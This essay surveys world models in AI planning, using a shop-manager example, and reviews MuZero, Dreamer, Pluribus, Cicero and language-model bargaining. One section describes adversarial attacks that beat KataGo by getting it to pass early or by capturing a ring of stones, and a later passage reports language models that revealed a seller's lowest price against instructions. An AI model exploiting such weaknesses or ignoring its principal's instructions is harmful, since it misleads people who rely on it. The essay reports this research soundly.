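Suppose that on half-price Fridays the bread shelf ends up empty 30 per cent of the time, with a few loaves left 40 per cent of the time, and nearly full 30 per cent of the time. The owner values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, so the expected value is $0.3 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 5$. A crude model that always predicts a few loaves left also gives 5. It is wrong on about six Fridays in ten, but it still gives the correct expected value for this policy and this value function.

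Then the owner promises leftover bread to a food bank, which needs to know whether to send a van. The value is now 0 if the shelf is empty and 1 otherwise. The true expected value is 0.7, but the crude model gives 1, so the van will make wasted trips. Only the true probabilities give both 5 for the first goal and 0.7 for the second, so a model that serves both goals must use them.

Grimm and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Adding policies or value functions can never enlarge the set of equivalent models, and if the planner may use any policy and any value function, only the true model is left. They also proved that the set shrinks at no less than a certain rate. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions, the number of dimensions in which a model can still vary is at most

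$$|\mathcal{S}|\,(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk).$$

In the 64-state shop with five actions, five policies and six value functions leave up to 18,560 of the 20,160 dimensions free, while 64 value functions leave none. But a single goal can require several value functions, because a planner revises its values repeatedly and the model has to be accurate for each revision.

This complements the proof by Richens and colleagues that an agent competent at enough deep goals must encode its environment's transition probabilities. An agent with few goals can succeed even if its model is wrong in many ways, but the model must become more accurate as the number of goals grows.

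Models are usually trained to predict the next state as well as possible, regardless of which predictions the planner needs. A model too small to predict everything then uses some of its capacity on things the planner will never use. Grimm and colleagues proved that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when the system could represent one. They then compared the two methods on toy tasks. The agent gathered data by acting at random, learned a model, planned with it and tried the resulting policy in the real environment. In a grid of four rooms and a game of catching a falling object, models trained for value equivalence did better in every setting, and their advantage was largest when they had the least capacity. They also did much better at balancing a pole on a cart, where the models were neural networks. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, is arguably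 a large-scale example of value equivalence.

All of these tasks had a fixed reward, so none of them included a change like the owner's promise to the food bank. After that promise, a model that had kept only what mattered for sales would have to learn about leftovers from scratch.

### More goals and smaller budgets

Walsh and colleagues give a cautious rule for a system that will face several tasks. The system solves a sample of them, finds which features matter in each, and keeps any that matter in at least one. Suppose ordering bread depends on six of the manager's 20 yes-or-no questions, and planning the staff rota depends on six, two of them shared with ordering bread. A model for both tasks needs ten questions, or 1,024 states. If a third task adds four more questions, the model needs 16,384 states.

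A designer could try to avoid this growth by building a separate model for each goal. Zhu allows for different models of different parts of the world, at different levels of detail. Separate models for bread and staffing would have only 64 states each. But neither could represent how a larger bread order leaves less money for wages, and much of a manager's work is making such trade-offs.

Another option is to accept a somewhat worse policy in exchange for a smaller model. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treat this as a problem of lossy compression, like shrinking a photograph until the missing detail becomes annoying. They use the rate-distortion function from information theory:

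$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \inf_{Z:\ \mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)] \leq D} I(X;Z)$$

$X$ is the true environment, about which the agent is uncertain, and $Z$ is a simplified model. $d$ measures the loss from using $Z$ in place of $X$, defined through an approximate form of value equivalence, and $I(X;Z)$ is the amount of information about $X$ that $Z$ retains. The whole function therefore gives the least information an agent must keep if it can tolerate an average loss of $D$. Their algorithm chooses a new simplified target in every episode as the agent learns more. They proved a limit on the reward the algorithm loses. This limit can be read as a guarantee for either the simplest model with a tolerable loss or the best model within a given capacity.

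Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of an environment made of $N$ smaller ones, where each action affects all of them at once. The maximum reward is 1 in the first, 1/2 in the second, and $1/n$ in the $n$th. They expect an agent to do reasonably well by learning the first few and ignoring the rest.

How well this works depends on how quickly the rewards fall, and $1/n$ falls slowly. If $N$ is 1,000 and every part yields its maximum reward, the first ten parts supply 39 per cent of the total and the first hundred supply 69 per cent. With a million parts, the first thousand supply only 52 per cent. If the maximum halved from each part to the next, the first ten would supply 99.9 per cent of the total, however many parts there were. A small model of a shop is enough if a few things, such as the rent and the opening hours, determine nearly all of its profit, but it may not be if the profit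 comes from thousands of small things.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the environments that the agent considered possible at the start. It doesn't cover an event to which the agent gave no probability, such as a discount chain opening across the road.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, take a more pessimistic view in "The Big World Hypothesis" (2024). They argue that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or its value function. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, had already described the idea in a 2023 notice about a talk by Javed.

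In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview, Sutton says it is obvious that an agent cannot model the world exactly, because the world contains many other agents. He was talking to investors, for example, and cared about what they were thinking, which no simulator could have shown him. A shop owner has the same difficulty with customers, since each of them has a mind as complicated as the owner's. Sutton concludes that every agent has to rely on severe approximations. The best approximation fits the part of the world where the agent is, and the agent has to keep adjusting it as it meets other parts.

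There is also a purely logical reason why no agent can have an exact model of its environment. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that an agent is part of its environment, so an exact model would have to contain a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. A shop manager whose plans affect the shop faces the same limit.

Neither argument shows that a small model is inadequate for a particular job. An exact model of the shop would include every crumb on the floor, and the theory of value equivalence explains why the manager doesn't need one. The hypothesis matters if there are more *relevant* features than the agent can hold, or if different features become relevant over time. Arumugam and Van Roy also assume that real environments exceed any agent's capacity, so they give the agent an easier target.

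In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried to make the hypothesis precise. They treat the world as an unbounded computer and the agent as a finite program that runs inside it. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent would be a finite patch of the grid. There are sequences of observations and actions that a patch of that size can never produce. A larger patch could produce more sequences, but the grid would still extend beyond it.

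They then give the agent an objective called interactivity:

$$\mathbb{I} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's future observations and actions, either with no input or with the past as input. Interactivity is high if the agent's future is complicated but its past makes that future predictable. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent that seeks an approximate version of interactivity is always limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

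The second half of that theorem depends mostly on the objective. The approximate version subtracts the prediction errors of an agent that keeps learning from those of a frozen copy. An agent that stops learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy, so its score is zero by definition. A shop manager has a different objective. If the street never changed and the manager had already learned everything relevant, the manager could stop learning and do just as well. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as a speculative thesis.

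Their experiment has a similar limitation, since the agent saw only its own actions. A standard deep network failed to sustain its interactivity, while a deep network without the usual nonlinear units sustained it and did better with more layers. These results are useful evidence about which networks can keep learning, but not about how large a model any practical task requires.

The interviewer at Sequoia Capital objected that several newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, and that this seems to work. Javed replied that large teams of engineers build those simulators, compare them with real roads and fix the differences, so in his view the learning continues, but people do it. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators and correct them from experience. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car is on the road. Javed and Sutton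 have a commercial interest in the conclusion, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. But the reply is fair, and it applies to the shop. If head office updates the manager's model every month, the manager can do without learning only until something important changes between updates.

The case for continual learning is therefore strong when an agent moves between many environments or stays in one that keeps changing, but weak when its model covers its whole domain.

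### The frame problem

All of this theory assumes that somebody can tell which features are relevant, a problem older than reinforcement learning. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described one form of it, which they called the frame problem, in 1969, when they tried to write down the effects of actions in formal logic. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With $n$ actions and $m$ changeable facts, a programmer might need as many as $mn$ statements, mostly about what stays the same. For the shop, with five actions and 20 yes-or-no questions, that is up to 100 statements.

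Logicians later found compact ways to state that nothing else changes. A learned transition function also deals with the original difficulty, because it predicts which features stay the same as well as which change. Daniel Dennett argued in "Cognitive Wheels" (1984) that a deeper problem remains. He imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. Its bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing the thousands it should ignore.

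Checking whether something is relevant takes time, even if the answer is no. Research on state abstraction has run into the same difficulty. Jong and Stone observed that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies", and that earlier tests for whether a system could ignore a feature required the true model of the environment. Walsh and colleagues' procedure often has to solve a task in full before it can identify the features the task didn't need, and they admit that this takes a daunting amount of time.

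Both groups propose that a system work out what matters only once, on easy tasks or sample tasks, and apply the answer to new ones. People presumably do something similar, since a new shop assistant already knows that the colour of the walls doesn't affect the price of milk. But Walsh and colleagues warn that the chosen features may be insufficient if the sample was small or the new task is rare. For example, a system that had learned from a hundred shops with working freezers could reasonably conclude that freezer temperature doesn't affect sales, which would be wrong for a shop whose freezer had broken.

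A system can also ignore most things, watch for failed predictions, and widen its model when they occur. This takes much less work than checking everything in advance, but it succeeds only if whatever the system ignored affects something it observes, early enough to act on. For example, a system that runs a shop and monitors only the till would not detect fish rotting in a back room until customers began to complain.

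### A coverage calculation

How often can a system afford to meet something outside its model? The following calculation is an illustration, and its rates are not measurements. Let $q$ be the probability that any one step of a task fails because of something the model doesn't cover. If the model covers 98 per cent of the situations that arise, and half of the others ruin the task, then $q$ is 1 per cent. If the steps are independent and one failure is enough to ruin the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

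$$(1-q)^n.$$

| Steps | Success with $q$ = 1% | Success with $q$ = 0.1% | Highest $q$ that still gives 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.022% |

To match a person who completes a 100-step task 80 per cent of the time, a system can fail at only about one step in 450. If the task is ten times as long and the person still succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the system's failure rate per step must be ten times lower.

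A system that can recover from surprises needs much less coverage. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten surprises before they do damage, a surprise rate of 1 per cent has the same effect as a rate of 0.1 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. To match the person's 80 per cent, it would have to repair about 78 per cent of its surprises. Improving recovery may be easier than improving the model tenfold, particularly if nobody can list what the model lacks.

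Treating steps as independent leaves out several things, which don't all change the result in the same direction. Surprises tend to come together, as when a power cut stops the till, the lights and the freezer at once. Suppose nine runs in ten meet no surprises, and the tenth meets them at 10 per cent of its steps. Surprises still occur at 1 per cent of steps on average, but 90 per cent of runs succeed, instead of the 37 per cent expected if steps were independent. But copies of one system have the same gaps, so a chain that used one system to manage a thousand shops could lose a day's trade in all of them at once.

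Failures can also make later failures more likely. After one wrong order the shop is in an unusual state, which the model probably predicts less well, so the next decision is riskier. If $q$ starts at 0.1 per cent and rises steadily to about 1.1 per cent by the hundredth step, the chance of success is about 55 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if $q$ stays at 0.1. A planner's search can also raise $q$, since it tends to select plans that exploit gaps in the model, and thieves look for such gaps on purpose.

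A system's chance of repairing a surprise also depends on the kind of surprise. It can repair only the surprises it notices, and those are probably close to what its model already covers. A system that repaired nine in ten of its surprises in a trial may do worse on a kind that never came up in the trial.

### People's models are partial too

Sutton describes the world as "massively more complex than your mind, than any agent". If he is right, neither people nor machines can model all of it. A system can outperform people with a model that leaves out most of the world, provided that its omissions harm performance less than theirs do.

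How much a system's model must cover therefore depends on which people it has to outperform. Suppose that on a task of 100 steps, a new assistant succeeds 40 per cent of the time, an experienced manager 80 per cent and the best manager in the chain 95 per cent. On the same illustrative assumptions, their failure rates per step are about 0.91, 0.22 and 0.05 per cent. A system that beats the assistant could still fail nearly 18 times as often per step as the best manager. The human rates include repairs, such as phoning a neighbour to borrow a freezer, so a fair comparison must also count the system's repairs.

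A person and a system will also leave different things out of their models. A shop owner may forget to check the freezer for a month, but guess that a regular who has stopped coming in is ill. A system could read the freezer's temperature every minute but have no data on why the regular stayed away. Which of them runs the shop better depends on how often each problem occurs and how much harm missing it does.

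## Experiments in games with fixed rules

A programmer can write out the whole transition function for Go, whereas a shop manager's model is always partial. Games with fixed rules are therefore a good place to test the fourth step of the argument, that a machine with a good enough model gains from its speed and capacity to search. Researchers have also used these games to test how much of the model a system can learn for itself.

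### AlphaZero

AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, about a decade earlier than many experts had expected. AlphaGo Zero then surpassed AlphaGo by learning only from games against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (Google DeepMind, 2026).

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a simulator in which programmers have written the rules of the game. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at what to play, and a value, which estimates who will win. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), AlphaZero's search uses the simulator for three things: working out the position after each move, supplying the legal moves, and recognising the end of the game.

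AlphaZero searches ahead from the current position and plays a move the search favours. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses match the search's choices and its values match the game results. The next search starts from better guesses, so it tends to find better moves. This loop needs no human games, but people still have to do some work for each new game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero needs hand-designed input and output layers, while some lesser-known programs generate theirs from a description of the rules.

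### One cycle of MuZero's planning

Schrittwieser and colleagues, who were at DeepMind at the time, took the simulator out of the search. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions instead:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The function $h$ turns recent observations, such as the last eight board positions in Go, into a hidden state $s^0$, an array of numbers. The function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined move $a^k$ and predicts the immediate reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state $s^k$. Like AlphaZero's network, $f$ outputs move probabilities $p^k$ and a value $v^k$.

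MuZero learns to predict only reward, value and move choice, so its hidden state doesn't have to resemble a Go board. It can leave out anything those predictions don't need, in keeping with value equivalence.

To choose a move in Go, MuZero does the following:

1. It converts the real position into a hidden state, which becomes the root of a search tree.
2. It follows imagined moves down the tree. At each point it takes the move $a$ with the highest score

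$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried the move, $Q(a)$ is the average value it found there, $P(a)$ is the network's first guess, and $c$ is about 1.25.

3. When it reaches a move it has not tried, it uses $g$ to predict the next hidden state and $f$ to estimate that state's value.
4. It updates the average value of every move on the path.
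5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has run 800 simulations, then plays one of the moves it tried most often. Once the opponent has replied, it starts again from the real board.

The score in step 2 favors both moves that have worked well and plausible moves that the search has hardly tried. Suppose after 100 simulations, move A has an average value of 0.55 from 60 tries and a first guess of 0.4, while move B has an average of 0.50 from 10 tries and a first guess of 0.2. A scores about 0.63 and B about 0.73, so the search tries B next, even though A has the higher average. If this try reaches a state with a value of only 0.3, B's average falls to 0.48.

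To train the model, the developers take a stretch of a recorded game and have MuZero predict five moves ahead. They adjust all three functions together to bring the predictions closer to the search's choices, the observed rewards and the final result.

### MuZero's results

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although it used less computation for each position it searched. In Go, MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but searching with its learned model still matched searching with the real rules when both had up to ten seconds.

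Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari games, giving it only the screen images, its past actions and the score. MuZero beat R2D2, the best earlier system without a model, in 42 of the games. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, learns more from each game by rerunning its search on old recordings. In the table, 100 per cent is the score of a human tester, and the playing times assume 60 frames a second.

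| System | Learned model? | Playing time per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | No | 19.8 years | 1,921% |
| MuZero | Yes | 10.6 years | 2,041% |
| LASER | No | 39 days | 431% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Yes | 39 days | 731% |

With a large amount of practice, the model raised the median score only modestly. It helped much more when practice was scarce, as it usually is outside games. But even the smaller amount of practice, 39 days of continuous play, is far more than a person needs to learn to play an Atari game.

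Extra search helped less in Atari games than in Go. The average score stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari. MuZero also played Atari games well with a single simulation, in effect following the network's first guess, because the network had already learned from planning during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers trained a comparable network without the model or the search, and it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. At least in that game, then, planning was useful mainly for training the network to choose good moves.

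These results support the fourth step of the argument, with the condition that the model is accurate enough for the search. MuZero's model predicts only one outcome for each action, and the method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

### Dreamer and Minecraft

MuZero uses its model to choose moves in real games, while the Dreamer series of programs uses a learned model for practice. Dreamer gathers some experience, learns to predict what follows from its actions, and improves its policy on sequences of events that the model generates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), later published in *Nature*, presents the third version, DreamerV3. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations.

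Minecraft is a video game in which players dig and build in a large landscape made of blocks. To get a diamond, a player usually has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. Because a diamond requires so many earlier steps, an agent that sought only immediate results would probably never get one.

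The game has no set goal, but the researchers chose one that a program can check, and the game's code fixes the effect of every action. This makes the diamond task a closed domain, even though the landscape is too large to explore completely.

Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, learned its model of Minecraft from recordings of people playing. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes this model as the first to simulate a wide range of the game's mechanics accurately. In earlier Minecraft models, the item in the player's hand could change for no reason, and buildings that nobody had built could appear. An agent that practises in such a model may learn to rely on a pickaxe it wouldn't have in the real game. Dreamer 4 also had more human help than DreamerV3, because a sequence of prompts guided it through the intermediate tasks.

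### How a poor player beats a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a Go program with an AlphaZero-style search and the full rules of the game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attacker programs solely to beat it. Each attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, so it could search ahead using KataGo's likely replies. KataGo stayed fixed while the attackers trained.

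The first attacker used 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, this attacker won 99.9 per cent of games by getting KataGo to pass too early. Once both players had passed, the game ended with the attacker ahead under the exact scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could affect the result, and the attacker lost all the next 1,000 games.

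The researchers repeated the training against the corrected version of KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured all of it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. Often this estimate dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
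|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. When it examines 10 million, a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. The program trained to attack KataGo plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it.

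People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others beat several more of the leading programs with the same method.

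In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023 the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, and 7 of 40 at 100,000, still by capturing rings. The researchers think that much more training of this kind might eventually make the attack impractical, but the defences they tested up to mid-2023 stopped only attacks their designers had already seen.

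KataGo's transition function had no errors because it came from the rules. The mistakes were in the network's estimates of who was winning. A search cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it relies on those estimates at the positions where it stops. Searching further only partly corrects them.

A system can therefore play at a superhuman level on average even if its model is badly wrong in places. How much these errors matter depends on whether anyone looks for them. Go players used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues' attack, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness.

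### When the game changes

The attack on KataGo did not change the game's rules. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that small changes to a game can also defeat a trained system. According to *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary by the university's engineering school, moving objects on the screen or changing their colours can be enough. Systems that plan cope better with variety, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide.

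People learn new games much faster than AI systems do. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that one kind of learning system may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while an average player usually works out even new mechanics in under ten hours. Researchers have proposed a test in which a system must win each of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store with no more practice than a person would need.

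The ten hours in this comparison leave out the years a person has already spent learning about the world. Togelius and colleagues note that designers fit games to human intuition and common sense, so a new player already knows that keys open doors and that fire burns. Even a game with fixed rules may therefore be easier for someone with a model of the world outside it.

Togelius and colleagues also claim that if a language model faces a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure". That is too strong for the best recent systems. In *GameReplica* (2026), AI agents had to explore 25 undocumented web games, each at five levels of difficulty, and write programs that reproduced them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.6 per cent overall, and the other five models scored between 4 and 43 per cent. The weaker models mostly failed while exploring, before they had written any of the program.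 Reproducing a game requires an agent to work out the rules from the effects of its own actions, but it does not show that the agent can win. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 measure play in unfamiliar games more directly.

A language model can also supply the simulator that a planner lacks. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2026), a language model turned information about a game into a program, which a conventional planner then searched. On ten games, four of them invented for the study, the combination matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine. This weakens the objection about simulators when a game's rules fit into a short program, but not when the domain is a street of shops.

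### What a closed game supplies

MuZero had to learn how its games worked, but it had several advantages that no shop manager has. One was that it could practice extensively without doing any harm when it lost. In 12 hours of training, it accumulated more than ten years of playing time on each Atari game.

MuZero also had a score that nobody could dispute. In a board game it received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and every improvement in its value estimates and move choices ultimately depended on those numbers. Togelius and colleagues describe programming as a similar game, with clear rules, defined goals and quick feedback from tests, and they think this helps explain why AI systems do it well. A shop's accounts also give some feedback, but the owner can't tell from them whether a higher profit this year was worth losing two good members of staff.

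Board games also pause while the player chooses a move. In real-time games, as in serving customers at a till, events continue while an agent is thinking. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) cites tests of leading models on fast 3D games, in which scores fell sharply under that condition.

Finally, MuZero had a complete list of possible moves. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and a Go player can place a stone on one of 361 points or pass. MuZero also received the legal moves for each real position, though not for the hypothetical positions in its search. A shopkeeper with too much bread has no complete list of options, which might include cutting the price, giving the loaves to a school, starting to sell sandwiches or persuading the café next door to place a regular order.

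## Experiments in which other players must be predicted

Much of the work in an open domain depends on guesses about people. For example, a shopkeeper who wants the café next door to place a regular order has to guess what its owner will accept. Yet programs have beaten people at some games without any model of how people play. Whether a program needs such a model depends largely on whether the other players' mistakes help or hurt it.

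### Poker

In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players hide some of their cards and can bet everything they have. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that it plays a fixed strategy and does not adapt to its opponents.

The theory behind it concerns the Nash equilibrium, a list of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Suppose a game has two players, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the rules favour neither. An equilibrium strategy then cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time. Whichever option the opponent picks, the expected score is

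$$\tfrac13(+1) + \tfrac13(0) + \tfrac13(-1) = 0.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy of choosing each move with equal probability only breaks even on average, even against a poor opponent. In poker, many mistakes lose money even if nobody tries to exploit them, so an equilibrium player profits from poor opponents without knowing what they do wrong. A program could win more by studying its opponents' habits and adapting to them, but opponents could then exploit it. For example, a player who switches to paper against someone who always plays rock will lose if that person changes to scissors.

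Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. After each practice hand, it went back over one player's decisions and calculated what each alternative would have earned. It kept a running total, called regret, for each action $a$:

$$R(a) = \sum_t \big[\,v_t(a) - v_t\,\big].$$

Here $v_t(a)$ is what the action would have earned on occasion $t$, and $v_t$ is what the player's current strategy earned. Pluribus then chose actions with higher regret more often. To keep the game manageable, it treated similar hands as identical and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

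Pluribus also searches ahead during a game, which is harder than in chess because some information is hidden. If a program assumes that its opponent will always mix rock, paper and scissors equally, playing rock every time looks as good as any other strategy, but an opponent who notices can win by always playing paper. Pluribus therefore considers four ways each player might continue: its own precomputed strategy, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. This is a rough model of players in general, with no information about any particular person.

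Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in winnings, played Pluribus five at a time for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm consider that a very high rate, but the standard error was 2.5, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

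### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee for equilibrium strategies does not extend to games with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each work out a different equilibrium and take their position in it, they will probably not be evenly spaced. Pluribus won at six-player poker anyway, perhaps because the game gives players few chances to cooperate.

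When players share a goal, one player's mistake hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples of a program that plans as if a person will play perfectly. In the competitive example, the program plans for 3 points and gets 7 when the person blunders. In the cooperative example, it plans for 8 points and gets 1 after a blunder.

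They tested this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup for 20 points, as often as they can in 400 time steps. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a small population of similar agents. Others trained with an imitation of human play, built from about 16 recorded games in each kitchen layout.

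The agents trained with agents like themselves scored very well together but much worse with a simulated person. In one kitchen with two pots, such an agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while its partner filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model used both pots.

In games with 60 real people, the agent trained on human play scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant, but the analysis left out 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the agent trained purely with copies of itself fell just short of significance ($p = 0.06$). The human model was poor in two of the kitchens, and Carroll and colleagues think this explains why it helped less there.

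Later work showed that an agent must also predict what its partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game with tomatoes as well as onions. One agent had trained with a pool of partners who made onion soup in different ways, but none of them preferred tomato. It ignored a person who was collecting only tomatoes, and spoiled the soup by adding onions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents, one of which was trained to handle diverse conventions. That agent did better with 25 human users than an expert human partner did, but the difference was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.045$).

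### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete to control its supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate in private, and then they all move at once. A player usually needs another player's support to advance, but nobody has to keep a promise.

Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reports that an earlier program, trained only by playing against itself, was superhuman in two-player versions but did badly in games with several people, even when there was no conversation, because it had not learned what human allies expect. Cicero therefore starts from records of 125,261 human games, about 40,000 of which include messages.

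On each turn, an imitation model first predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversation. Cicero then adjusts the predictions, on the assumption that players also look after their own interests. If the imitation model gives a move $a$ the probability $\tau(a)$, and the move is worth $Q(a)$ to the player, the adjusted probability is proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

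The number $\lambda$ sets how closely the prediction follows past human play. Suppose an ally has promised to leave a border alone. The imitation model gives an 80 per cent chance that the ally keeps the promise, but attacking would be worth 0.2 more to the ally than keeping it. With $\lambda = 1$, the predicted chance of an attack is 23 per cent, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 65 per cent.

Cicero next uses these predictions to pick a good move for itself. It also picks the plausible move by the player it is writing to that would help Cicero most. A language model turns this pair of moves into a message, such as a request for support into Bulgaria. Filters then remove messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or reveal too much. Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, it offered England a truce. If England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85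 per cent chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and moved its own fleet away. If England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90 per cent chance of an attack and kept its armies on the coast.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Its opponents were league players with five minutes to negotiate each turn, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would do against the best players with more time. Cicero also modelled how a message would affect only the current turn, not a relationship over the whole game.

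### Language models that bargain

General language models could barely play Diplomacy in early 2025. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three of the models tested finished even a minimal, single-player version. By August, in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues had built a harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers, that let a fairly small model reliably complete full games without special training. Larger models played better. In *DipLLM* (2025), Xu, Chai and colleagues trained a language model to choose orders for one unit at a time, and they claim it surpassed Cicero with 1.5 per cent of Cicero's training data. Neither result is a substitute for a record like Cicero's against people who could talk and change sides.

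Comparisons with people are more common in bargaining. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes and been coached just before the task. Software meant to help the agents reason about joint intentions improved weak and mid-level models a lot, but the best models only a little.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its price negotiations, people opened near $230,000, the middle of the range both sides could accept. Every model acting as a buyer opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller would take. That is not obviously a bad opening for a buyer, but several models acting as sellers revealed their lowest price early, against instructions. The paper also claims that better models do not negotiate better, but it compared "mini" and "nano" versions of OpenAI's models, so the claim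 doesn't extend to models like GPT-5.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several language models played the same trading games, with people and models playing separately. The two groups gained about as much overall, but the models accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of a sense of fairness. A good total can hide a weakness, because a trader who accepts most offers may do well among similar traders but badly against a person who notices.

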